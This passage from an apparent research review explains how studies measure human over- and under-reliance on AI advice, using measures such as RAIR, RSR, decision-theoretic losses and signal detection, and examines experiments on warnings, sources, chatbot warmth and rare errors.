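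Weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer| = 50 / 100 = 0.5

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If the AI had suggested 200 and the person had moved to 250, the weight would also be 0.5, even though they would have moved away from the truth. Bo and colleagues therefore judge each piece of advice against the person's first guess. A suggestion of 350 is wrong but still good advice for someone who guessed 300.

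### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use two measures that take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the questions that the person got wrong at first and the AI got right. It is the share of these on which the person switched to the right answer:

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected by following the AI / wrong first answers on which the AI was right = 21 / 30 = 0.70

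Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the questions that the person got right at first and the AI got wrong. It is the share of these on which the person held firm:

RSR = right first answers kept against wrong advice / right first answers on which the AI was wrong = 4 / 10 = 0.40

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and the ideal is 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues report them as a pair because either is easy to maximise alone. A person who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never follows it has the reverse.

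Together, the two numbers measure how well the participant tells good advice from bad. When she and the AI disagreed, she followed it 70% of the time when it was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, so its correctness made little difference to her decision. She got 25 of the 40 disagreements right. If she had chosen at random which 27 to follow the AI on, she would have got 23.5 right on average. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, offers other measures of this ability.

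RAIR and RSR also show whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. According to Schemmer and colleagues, they do if:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

IA is the number of questions the person first got right and the AI got wrong, and CA is the number the person first got wrong and the AI got right. The left side is how many right answers the person adds by resisting bad advice, and the right side is how many they lose by rejecting good advice. The formula assumes that people keep their answers when the AI agrees with them. In the example, the participant adds 0.40 × 10 = 4 right answers and loses 0.30 × 30 = 9, so she scores 75, five below the AI's 80.

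With a RAIR of 0.70, she would need an RSR above 0.90 to beat the AI. Beating the AI gets harder as it improves, because she has fewer of its errors to catch and more of its right answers to reject by mistake.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI perform better together than either does alone. The participant's reliance does not meet that standard, despite an uplift of 15 points.

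### The same answers can show overreliance or under-reliance

Researchers also disagree about the denominator when they calculate overreliance and under-reliance. The traditional measure of overreliance divides wrong final answers by all the questions on which the AI was wrong. RSR implies a smaller denominator, since it counts only the questions that the person had right to begin with. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list divide by all initial disagreements. The participant's answers give very different results under the three definitions:

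| Denominator | Overreliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 16 / 20 = 80% | 9 / 80 = 11% |
| Wrong advice when she was right at first, or right advice when she was wrong | 6 / 10 = 60% | 9 / 30 = 30% |
| All initial disagreements | 6 / 40 = 15% | 9 / 40 = 22.5% |

The first two rows suggest that she follows the AI too readily, while the last row suggests that she doesn't follow it enough. All the figures are correct. The first two rows show how she responds when the AI is wrong or right, which helps predict how she would do with a less accurate AI. The last row shows which kind of mistake made her miss more questions in this test. She missed nine by rejecting good advice and only six by accepting bad advice, mainly because the AI was right in three-quarters of their disagreements.

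Two studies that both report "overreliance" may therefore not be comparable. Researchers can fix this by publishing the counts for all eight combinations, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

### How often people rely and how well they choose

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the traditional definition leads to a contradiction. When people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they apparently should have relied on it more. Yet the traditional measure often attributes most of their losses to accepting wrong advice. In the example, the participant's score with AI help falls between her score alone and the AI's, yet her overreliance is 80%.

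Their solution is to separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two disagree, which is 27 / 40 = 67.5% for the participant. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, and chooses between them as well as the available information allows. The comparison uses four scores:

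- The baseline is the better of the two scores that the person and the AI achieve alone, which is 80.
- The benchmark (R) is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the questions contain enough clues to show who is right in every disagreement, it is 90. The other 10 questions are out of reach because both the person and the AI got them wrong.
- The constrained benchmark (Rᵐ) is the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI in only 27 disagreements would follow it in 27 of the 30 where it was right, and score 50 + 27 + 10 = 87.
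- The actual score (B) is 75.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, Δ, is what the person and the AI could gain by working together. Here it is 10 points. Guo and colleagues express the two kinds of loss as fractions of it:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ = (90 − 87) / 10 = 0.3

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ = (87 − 75) / 10 = 1.2

The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, or 75%, so the participant's 67.5% is slight under-reliance. This accounts for only three of the questions she loses. She loses the other 12 by following the AI on the wrong questions. The two losses add up to more than 1 because she would have done better by always following the AI.

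The benchmark of 90 holds only if she could have known who was right. If the questions held no clues, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, the benchmark would fall to 80, and working together would gain nothing. Real tasks lie between these extremes, and their benchmark is hard to estimate because each question is usually a unique text. Guo and colleagues mostly used an upper limit, calculated as if the right choice were knowable in every observed case. As a check, they also calculated a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and they reached the same conclusions.

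The method was applied to three published experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little over simply following the AI, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing a benefit from people and the AI working together.

In another study, people answered logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations did not help, and the original researchers suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore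 have achieved little, and participants needed help recognising which of its answers were wrong.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some answered before seeing the advice, while others saw it straight away. The results provide evidence on whether the sequential protocol itself changes behaviour.

### What improves reliance?

Schemmer and colleagues used their two measures to test whether explanations help. They analysed answers from 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's answer, and judged again. About half also saw which words had most influenced the AI.

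| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| RSR | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because following it more often regardless of whether it was right would also have lowered RSR. That inference is weak, since the data are also compatible with RSR falling by about 10 points, as much as RAIR rose. The accuracy figures are better evidence. Half of the advice was wrong, so following more of it indiscriminately would not have raised accuracy. Yet accuracy rose by 2.5 points in the group with explanations and fell by 1.6 points in the other group, a significant difference (p = 0.02).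 But neither group did significantly better with the AI than without it.

Bo and colleagues tested ways to reduce overreliance on a language model. Each of their 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and two questions about jars, first alone and then with advice. The researchers had generated the advice in advance with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One group saw the plain advice, a second also saw a warning to check it, a third saw it with the words the model was less certain of highlighted, and a fourth received guidance that did not state the answer outright.

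The three changes reduced overreliance, but generally by making people follow less advice, whether good or bad. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. Leaving the answer implicit helped people keep their own correct answers in both tasks, but they needed significantly more time.

The implicit answer resembles a group of methods called cognitive forcing. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes these as interventions at the moment of decision that interrupt quick judgements and lead people to think analytically. Other examples are delaying the advice and requiring an extra step to see it. The idea is that people often have the knowledge to spot a bad answer but don't stop to use it.

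Raees and Papangelis examined the effects of such methods in a review of 22 experiments. Seven reported better reliance, five worse, and six no clear effect. Cognitive forcing, second opinions and one type of logical explanation improved reliance. Explanations that pointed to similar examples or highlighted important features had no effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. Reliance was worse when tasks were difficult, when the AI made a poor first impression, or when people assessed their own ability.

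This summary is a weak guide for designers. Most of its entries cite only one or two experiments, and the entry for cognitive forcing cites a single experiment from 2021. The "no effect" entry for highlighted features omits Schemmer and colleagues' positive result. Task difficulty is also a condition of the test rather than a feature designers add to improve reliance.

Effort is another recurring explanation. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people rely on an AI less blindly when a correct answer is worth the trouble of checking. For example, they might check an email to their boss more carefully than a label for the mood of a tweet. If so, people may rely on an AI more carelessly in an online experiment that offers a small bonus than when deciding about their own medicines.

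The participants and AI systems studied also limit what the review can show. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly people recruited online. Someone with no experience of fake reviews has little basis for rejecting a wrong verdict from the AI, so a low RSR among novices is weak evidence of how a professional would do. Seven of the experiments simulated the AI, and most of the rest used systems that sort cases into categories, such as loans to approve or reject. Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate reliance on AI that generates text as highly underexplored.

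### Does answering first change the final answer?

Twenty of the 22 experiments used the sequential protocol, at least in part. It gives researchers the participant's first answer, which they need to calculate RAIR and RSR, but it may also alter the behaviour they are measuring. Someone who has already worked on a question is better prepared to criticise the advice, and may also feel attached to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge both effects and suggest that this attachment may explain why RAIR was so low in their experiment.

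Bo and colleagues defend the protocol by arguing that people recruited online have no stake in the questions, so they may accept advice without thinking if it appears immediately. That would make overreliance look worse than it is. Asking for a first answer gets them engaged, as when a student tries a problem before checking it with a chatbot.

Both sides therefore expect an initial answer to reduce overreliance, but they disagree about which condition is closer to real use. In the re-arrest experiment, the original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the advice immediately. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that answering first brought people closer to the best reliance level. But it also slightly increased their discrimination loss, so they were no better at recognising which advice to follow.

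Requiring an answer before showing the advice also complicates studies of cognitive forcing. It makes people think at the moment of decision, so it is arguably a form of cognitive forcing itself. If every group in an experiment has to answer first, even the control group gets some of the treatment, and the experiment may underestimate how much another forcing method would help people who normally see the advice at once.

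The protocol works better for users who already have an answer when they consult the assistant, such as a programmer who asks it to review a function she has written. The man with the sore back asks the chatbot because he doesn't know the answer. If a researcher made him guess first, he would probably give up the guess readily, and a high RAIR would show only that he had never believed it.

For such cases, Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead having other people answer the questions without AI and using their answers to predict what each user would have said. This avoids interrupting the user, but the user's first answer is estimated rather than observed. The method is more reliable for measuring how a group responds to advice than for determining whether the AI changed a particular person's mind.

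### When the AI is rarely wrong

RSR depends on the questions that the person got right and the AI got wrong, and there may be few of these. In the example there are only 10, so one more switch would change RSR by 0.1. The participant succeeded on four of the 10, so her true RSR could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.69. Her RAIR is based on 30 questions, so its range is narrower, from about 0.52 to 0.83.

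The numbers were even smaller in the Delft loan experiment, where the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants. Each participant therefore had at most three chances to resist wrong advice, and fewer if any of their first answers were also wrong. Group averages can still be informative, but an individual's score is almost meaningless.

Researchers can get more cases by making the AI wrong more often. Schemmer and colleagues' system was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that half of the verdicts participants saw were wrong. At its normal accuracy, the system would have made about two errors in 16 reviews, and participants would have initially judged about one of those two reviews correctly. However, participants who notice frequent errors may become more careful than they would be with an AI that is usually right.

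The problem grows as models improve. If an AI were wrong on 2% of questions, and the participant were right on half of those, she would meet one informative case per 100 questions. Measuring her RSR as precisely as in the example would take 1,000 questions. Experiments on strong models therefore need very many answers or deliberately inserted errors.

RAIR and RSR can also mislead when researchers compare people with different abilities, because each person's first answers determine which questions count. A novice gets many easy questions wrong, and good advice on those may be obviously right. An expert's wrong answers are mostly on hard questions, so the expert may have a lower RAIR even if both people would respond in the same way to the same advice on the same question.

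### From single answers to conversations

Chat studies often lack a first answer, a single piece of advice, or both, so researchers have adapted the categories by dropping some of the information in the eight combinations.

In *ChatBench*, the experiment with exam questions, some participants gave a first answer and then talked freely with a chatbot. A chatbot may suggest two answers in one conversation, or none, so the researchers reported how answers changed without sorting the changes by whether the advice was right. By this method, the invented participant would look almost the same as the real ones, because she corrected 21 of 40 wrong answers (53%, against their 54%) and changed 6 of 60 right answers to wrong ones (10%, the same as theirs). The figures show whether the conversation helped, but not whether someone lost a right answer because the chatbot misled them or because they misread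 a correct reply.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants saw advice without first giving their own answer. In August 2024, 308 people answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one fixed, chatbot-style reply. Half of the replies were wrong, and the researchers varied whether the replies included an explanation or links to sources.

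| Contents of the reply | Agreement when the reply was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong replies. Sources without an explanation made people agree more with right replies and less with wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so this benefit may not hold for a chatbot that cites poor or invented ones.

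The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so more than half of the participants would probably have given the wrong answer without any advice. The last column therefore does not show that the AI misled three-quarters of the participants. The difficulty of the questions also explains why people who saw only an answer agreed with wrong replies more often than with right ones. The comparison between types of reply is sound because the researchers assigned them to questions at random.

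In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), Zheng, Hao and colleagues studied free conversations in which students gave no first answer before the chatbot replied. In autumn 2023, 182 university students used ChatGPT-4 during short quizzes in subjects such as physics and economics. The researchers classified 315 conversations by whether the chatbot's reply was correct, whether it was relevant to the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. They treated every incorrect reply as irrelevant, which left 12 possible categories. GPT-4o assigned the first three labels and matched human annotators in more than 85% of the cases they checked.

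Zheng and colleagues concluded that the students did not over-rely on the chatbot. Students ignored a correct and relevant reply and got the answer wrong in 46 conversations, but followed an incorrect reply and got the answer wrong in only 13. However, the chatbot gave 212 correct and relevant replies and only 56 incorrect ones, so the two mistakes were almost equally common as a share of the opportunities for each, at 22% and 23%.

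The largest category, with 66 conversations, falls outside the eight combinations. Zheng and colleagues call it "failed application", meaning that the student followed a correct reply and still got the answer wrong. In their example, two students asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy, and both received the right one. One correctly divided 100 by 293. The other divided by 20, apparently because they had not converted a temperature from Celsius to kelvins. The second student seems to have accepted good advice, so neither overreliance nor under-reliance describes the mistake.

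The example also shows how difficult it is to judge whether someone followed advice. Its category requires the student to have followed the advice, but Zheng and colleagues describe the student as not following it. The totals suggest the same difficulty. Students who followed a correct and relevant reply got the final answer right in 65 of 131 conversations, and those who followed an incorrect reply got it right in 17 of 30. If following a reply had meant adopting its answer, the first group would nearly always have been right and the second nearly always wrong. The students were often asking for a formula or a step, and did the rest themselves.

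For longer texts, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the AI's output a person uses. One option is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, which can show how much a user's text changed between the draft and the final version. Two other options are measuring how similar sentences or paragraphs are in meaning, and recording what the user adopts at each turn. The turn-by-turn record could show whether an early suggestion shaped everything that followed.

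These methods can detect partial reliance, but the amount of text a person adopts is a poor guide to its importance. If the man copied the chatbot's advice into his diary but changed "aspirin first" to "ibuprofen first", that one word would lose him the aspirin's protection. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording which components of an answer people accept. For the man, these might be that he can combine the two medicines, that the aspirin comes first, and that he should wait half an hour.

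A researcher could then apply the sequential protocol to each component and calculate RAIR and RSR as before. But they would have to ask the man about the order and timing of his tablets before he spoke to the chatbot. He would learn from the questions that order and timing matter, which the plain yes left out.

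## How often do users notice that an answer is wrong?

Researchers can test whether users notice a wrong answer, without hinting that it might be wrong, by showing them the answer and watching whether they accept it. In a seeded-error study, researchers mix answers that contain known mistakes with correct ones and record what people do with each, so they can calculate the share of errors that people missed.

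In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people each answered three questions using ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and people's final answers agreed with the wrong answer in nine of those 13. Their average confidence in those nine was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a right answer (5.97). Thirteen errors are too few to compare different kinds of reply, so the researchers prepared the replies themselves for their main experiment.

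How often people notice chatbot errors varies with how plausible and common the errors are, whether people see a warning, and whether they can check the answer elsewhere. The measured rate also depends on how researchers define noticing. Some ask people to rate the accuracy of each answer, which prompts them to look for mistakes. Others infer whether people noticed an error from their final answers or finished work.

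### Separating skill from suspicion

The share of errors caught is misleading on its own, because a person who rejects every answer catches every error. Researchers therefore also count how often people reject correct answers, and analyse both numbers with signal detection theory. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines a hit as a signal that someone correctly reports, a miss as a signal they overlook, and a false alarm as noise they mistake for a signal. Here the signal is an error in the answer, so a false alarm is a correct answer that the user rejects.

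Suppose a user reads 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and flags the ones she doubts:

| | Flags the answer | Accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong answers | 12 hits | 8 misses |
| 80 right answers | 8 false alarms | 72 correct acceptances |

Her hit rate is 12 / 20 = 0.60, and her false-alarm rate is 8 / 80 = 0.10. The theory assumes that each answer gives her some feeling that it is wrong, and that she flags it when the feeling passes a threshold. Wrong answers produce a stronger feeling on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

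d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the user cannot tell wrong answers from right ones, and higher values mean she can tell them apart better.

Response bias is her general readiness to flag. One measure of it is the criterion, c, which is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between the two averages:

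c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.51

Her criterion is above 0, the neutral value, so she leans towards accepting answers. Some researchers report β instead, which is e raised to the power c × d′, or about 2.2 here. A β above 1 also indicates a lean towards accepting answers.

These estimates need many answers. With only 20 errors, her true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.2. The formula also fails if someone catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study in which people judged whether images showed a hazard, used a common correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. When there are few trials, the correction largely determines the score. For example, a participant who catches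 four out of four wrong answers gets a corrected hit rate of 0.875.

### Subtle errors and general warnings

A notice such as "this chatbot can make mistakes" doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it may make users more suspicious of every answer. The table compares this kind of notice with help that makes wrong answers easier to recognise, such as a link to a good source.

| | No help | More suspicion | Better discrimination |
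|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, of 20 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Right answers flagged, of 80 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.96 |
| Criterion | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Answers judged correctly, of 100 | 84 | 79 | 87 |

A study that counted only caught errors would show the same improvement from both kinds of help. But the suspicious user catches three more errors and raises eight more false alarms, so she judges fewer answers correctly overall. She is still better off if a missed error does her more than about 2.7 times (8 / 3) as much harm as a false alarm. For the man with the sore back, a false alarm means only an unnecessary question to a pharmacist, so he should probably be quite suspicious.

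Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a general warning and varied how plausible the errors were. They showed 419 people in the US 18 answers each from GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Six answers were right, six had a subtle error and six had a blatant one. In one set, "white" in the right answer became "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and neon green in the blatant one. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 as catching an error.

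| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle errors caught | 25% | 32% |
| Blatant errors caught | 48% | 57% |
| Average rating of right answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |

Random ratings would have caught 40% of the errors, so participants did worse than chance on the subtle ones. They tended to believe the answers they saw, which led them to rate 72% of the right answers as accurate but also to accept plausible wrong ones.

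The warning worked better than the one in the invented example because it lowered ratings of wrong answers and barely changed ratings of right ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that it improved detection without causing blind scepticism. The effect was small: the warning explained about 1% of the variation in ratings for subtle errors and 2% for blatant ones. It also did not stop people from liking or sharing false answers.

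The ratings could also partly reflect a change in bias. If the warning only made people more willing to give the lowest ratings, it would have pushed many doubtful wrong answers into that range but very few right ones, since most right answers were rated well above it. Ruling this out would require knowing how often each group rated right answers as inaccurate. Other evidence on warnings is mixed. Nahar and colleagues cite a study in which warnings reduced trust in authentic news, and the warning that Bo and colleagues tested improved appropriate reliance in only one of two tasks. A general warning can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but a designer can't tell whether it has by measuring only the errors people catch.

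### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* shows why the distinction is useful. Half of its prepared replies were wrong. Signal detection measures follow from the published agreement rates if one treats disagreeing with a reply as flagging it:

| Contents of the reply | Wrong replies rejected | Right replies rejected | d′ | Criterion |
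|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Explanations mainly raised the criterion, so people accepted more replies, both right and wrong, while sources mainly raised sensitivity (d′). In the researchers' own model, the odds ratio for the effect of sources on agreement was 0.44 times as large for wrong replies as for right ones (p = 0.002). Sensitivity was still close to zero in every condition, and negative without sources, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people guessed wrong. These values are therefore useful for comparing types of reply but are a poor measure of how well people detect errors in general.

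Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on one in all four tasks that offered them. When the reply was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. They also spent about twice as long on the task. Participants chose whether to click, so those who clicked may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

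Three of the 12 wrong replies with explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory replies, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones (p = 0.002). The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so agreement may have been lower because those questions were easier.

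Older experiments also suggest that people catch more errors when they have something to check against. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of early research by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes a 2023 experiment in which people agreed with 61% of wrong answers, but with 47% when they also saw background information. In another experiment, from 2022, people found 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries when the AI also criticised its own work. These figures don't show how many right answers people rejected.

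### Does it help to check elsewhere?

People who use a chatbot can normally use a search engine too. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let participants use any resources they liked and used a browser extension to record the pages they opened. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and three of the suggestions were wrong.

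Checking turned out to be a habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for every question, and 63 opened none at all. People with more trust in chatbots were much less likely to look. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference, so people did not check its wrong answers more than its right ones. (Public chat logs offer another view of checking, without the experimenter.)

The number of ordinary web pages that people opened did not predict whether they answered correctly. This may be because of how the researchers chose the errors. For each question, the chatbot suggested the most common misleading answer from search results, so a quick search could confirm it. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot suggested the mosquito, but the right answer was a tigress from Champawat. Web pages would probably have helped more if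 the errors had been ones that any search would expose.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who generally used other AI systems more were more accurate, but a given person did no better on the questions where they used them more than usual. The people who used them more may have differed in some other way, such as how carefully they worked. Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI systems as a strategy, but these results give it little support.

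The factors that predicted accuracy also look different once bias and sensitivity are separate. The figures below are changes in the log-odds of a right answer when each factor rises by one standard deviation:

| Factor | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 0.54 | −0.37 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | −1.55 | 0.91 |
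| Knowledge of AI terms | −0.15 (not significant) | 0.41 |

Trust, familiarity and perceived difficulty each helped when the chatbot was right and hurt when it was wrong, or the reverse, as a change in bias toward accepting or rejecting its answers would. Knowledge of AI terms is the factor most likely to have improved participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it helped when the chatbot was wrong and did not clearly hurt when it was right. However, its overall effect on accuracy fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). Participants rated difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided that the chatbot was wrong.

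### A friendly chatbot

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a warm manner makes people accept more errors. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half saw the same answers in a friendly style, with emojis, emotional words and an opening "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (log-odds 0.72, p = 0.030). The plausible range is wide, from about 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds.

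The researchers emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. However, the estimate for right answers was almost the same (0.66, p = 0.057), and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. It is more likely that warmth made people more inclined to agree in general. That would be a change in bias, and a warm chatbot that was usually right might even improve its users' results.

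Warmth also had no significant effect on accuracy when the chatbot was wrong (−0.29, p = 0.35), but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude real harm. There were four options, so part of the extra agreement may have come from people who would otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked, either. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained their decisions, and four of them held it against the chatbot.

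### What people do when they keep an error

People often use a chatbot to produce a piece of work, where an error does harm if it ends up in the final version. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4 on three tasks. The researchers instructed the chatbot to make particular errors and to defend them if anyone objected. Participants had 15 minutes for each task.

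| Task | Seeded errors | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in the desert | A wrong ranking with false reasons | How much worse the person's ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the errors left in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong prices | Share of the errors left in the plan |

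The survival task gives the clearest result. Each person did it once alone and once with the chatbot, and the rankings were significantly worse with the chatbot in both settings. Common sense might have caught some of the bad advice. In the moon setting, the chatbot ranked a box of matches third, although matches don't burn without oxygen and the experts had ranked them last.

The other two tasks had no comparison without the chatbot, and Liu and colleagues show their results as distributions of scores across participants. These scores are not detection rates, because participants could avoid an error without noticing it. A summary omits most of an article's details, so the writer may have left out an altered fact for lack of room. In the travel task, someone who never asked about a museum would not have seen its false price. The scores also ignore false alarms, so a person who deleted everything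 the chatbot wrote would get a perfect score.

To find out how people with high and low scores worked, the researchers logged their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. They cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar windows. This produced 154 groups, of which 54 passed their tests of reliability and 18 had unusually high or low overreliance. From these, they describe five patterns:

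| Behaviour | Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Pattern absent | Read the task page closely at the start |
| Returning to the chatbot's answer | Survival | Looked back before placing each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items independently |
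| Moving around the page | Summary | Scrolled quickly to obvious places and pasted long passages | Went to particular words and changed them |
| Pausing before a new prompt | Survival | Hesitated, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Pattern absent |

In the last pattern, people had apparently noticed that something was wrong but accepted the answer anyway. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me". A count of accepted errors would not distinguish them from people who never doubted the answer. But only nine people showed this pattern, and the chatbot had been instructed never to back down. With a model that sometimes admits its mistakes, the same questions might have exposed the error.

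All five patterns are correlations. The researchers didn't assign people to paste less or read more, so the study can't show that either habit would help them catch errors. People who were tired, short of time or uninterested may have both pasted more and checked less. Some of the link between pasting and missed errors is mechanical, since anyone who pastes a whole paragraph pastes its errors too. Each person received one score per task, which the researchers attached to every window of that person's log, so the data don't show what the person was doing when they missed a particular error.

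Liu and colleagues suggest that software could respond to these signs, for example by highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes a long passage. They acknowledge having too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. A sensible next step would be to show the highlights to a randomly chosen half of users and count both the errors users catch and the correct details they remove.

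### When errors are rare

Half or more of the answers in these rating and question experiments were wrong. The error rate in real use depends on the question. In the test by Kousar and colleagues, GPT-5.6-terra was wrong on about 45% of questions about painkillers. But models have improved quickly on general facts. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that two search-equipped models had both answered badly, but current models got most of them right, so the researchers had to write harder ones.

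Signal detection theory predicts that people will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, even if their ability stays the same. The reason is that the best threshold changes. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, there is an optimal criterion that maximises the expected value of the outcomes. In terms of β, it is:

Best β = (share of right answers / share of wrong answers) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

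If both mistakes cost the same, a user with a d′ of 1.53 who sets her threshold perfectly would get these results:

| Wrong answers per 100 | Errors caught | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 22% |
| 20 | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.05% |

Missing 96% of errors can therefore be reasonable when a system is nearly always right, but not when an error is dangerous. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and 2 in 100 answers are wrong, the best policy is to catch about 57% of the wrong answers and flag about 9% of the right ones.

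That policy would be hard to keep up. Suppose the user from the first example continued to flag 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 20 out of 1,000 answers were wrong, she would flag 110, and 98 of those would be right. Many people would stop checking if they found about eight right answers for every wrong one.

Experiments on other tasks confirm the basic effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often the target appeared in the material people labelled. As targets became rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms, which is what a change in threshold would produce. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the cases contained one.

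Combining several people's judgements usually reduced mistakes, but in that condition it increased the miss rate. If each reviewer is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it. The targets in these experiments were not chatbot errors, so the size of the effect may differ, but its direction is probably the same. Studies that seed many errors may therefore overestimate how often people catch them in daily use.

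Participants can adjust to an error rate only if they know it or can guess it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants received no warning that half the replies were wrong and no feedback after each question, so some may have treated the system as if it were usually right. A better test would present the same errors at several frequencies, over enough answers for people to learn what to expect.

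### Checking work that an assistant did alone

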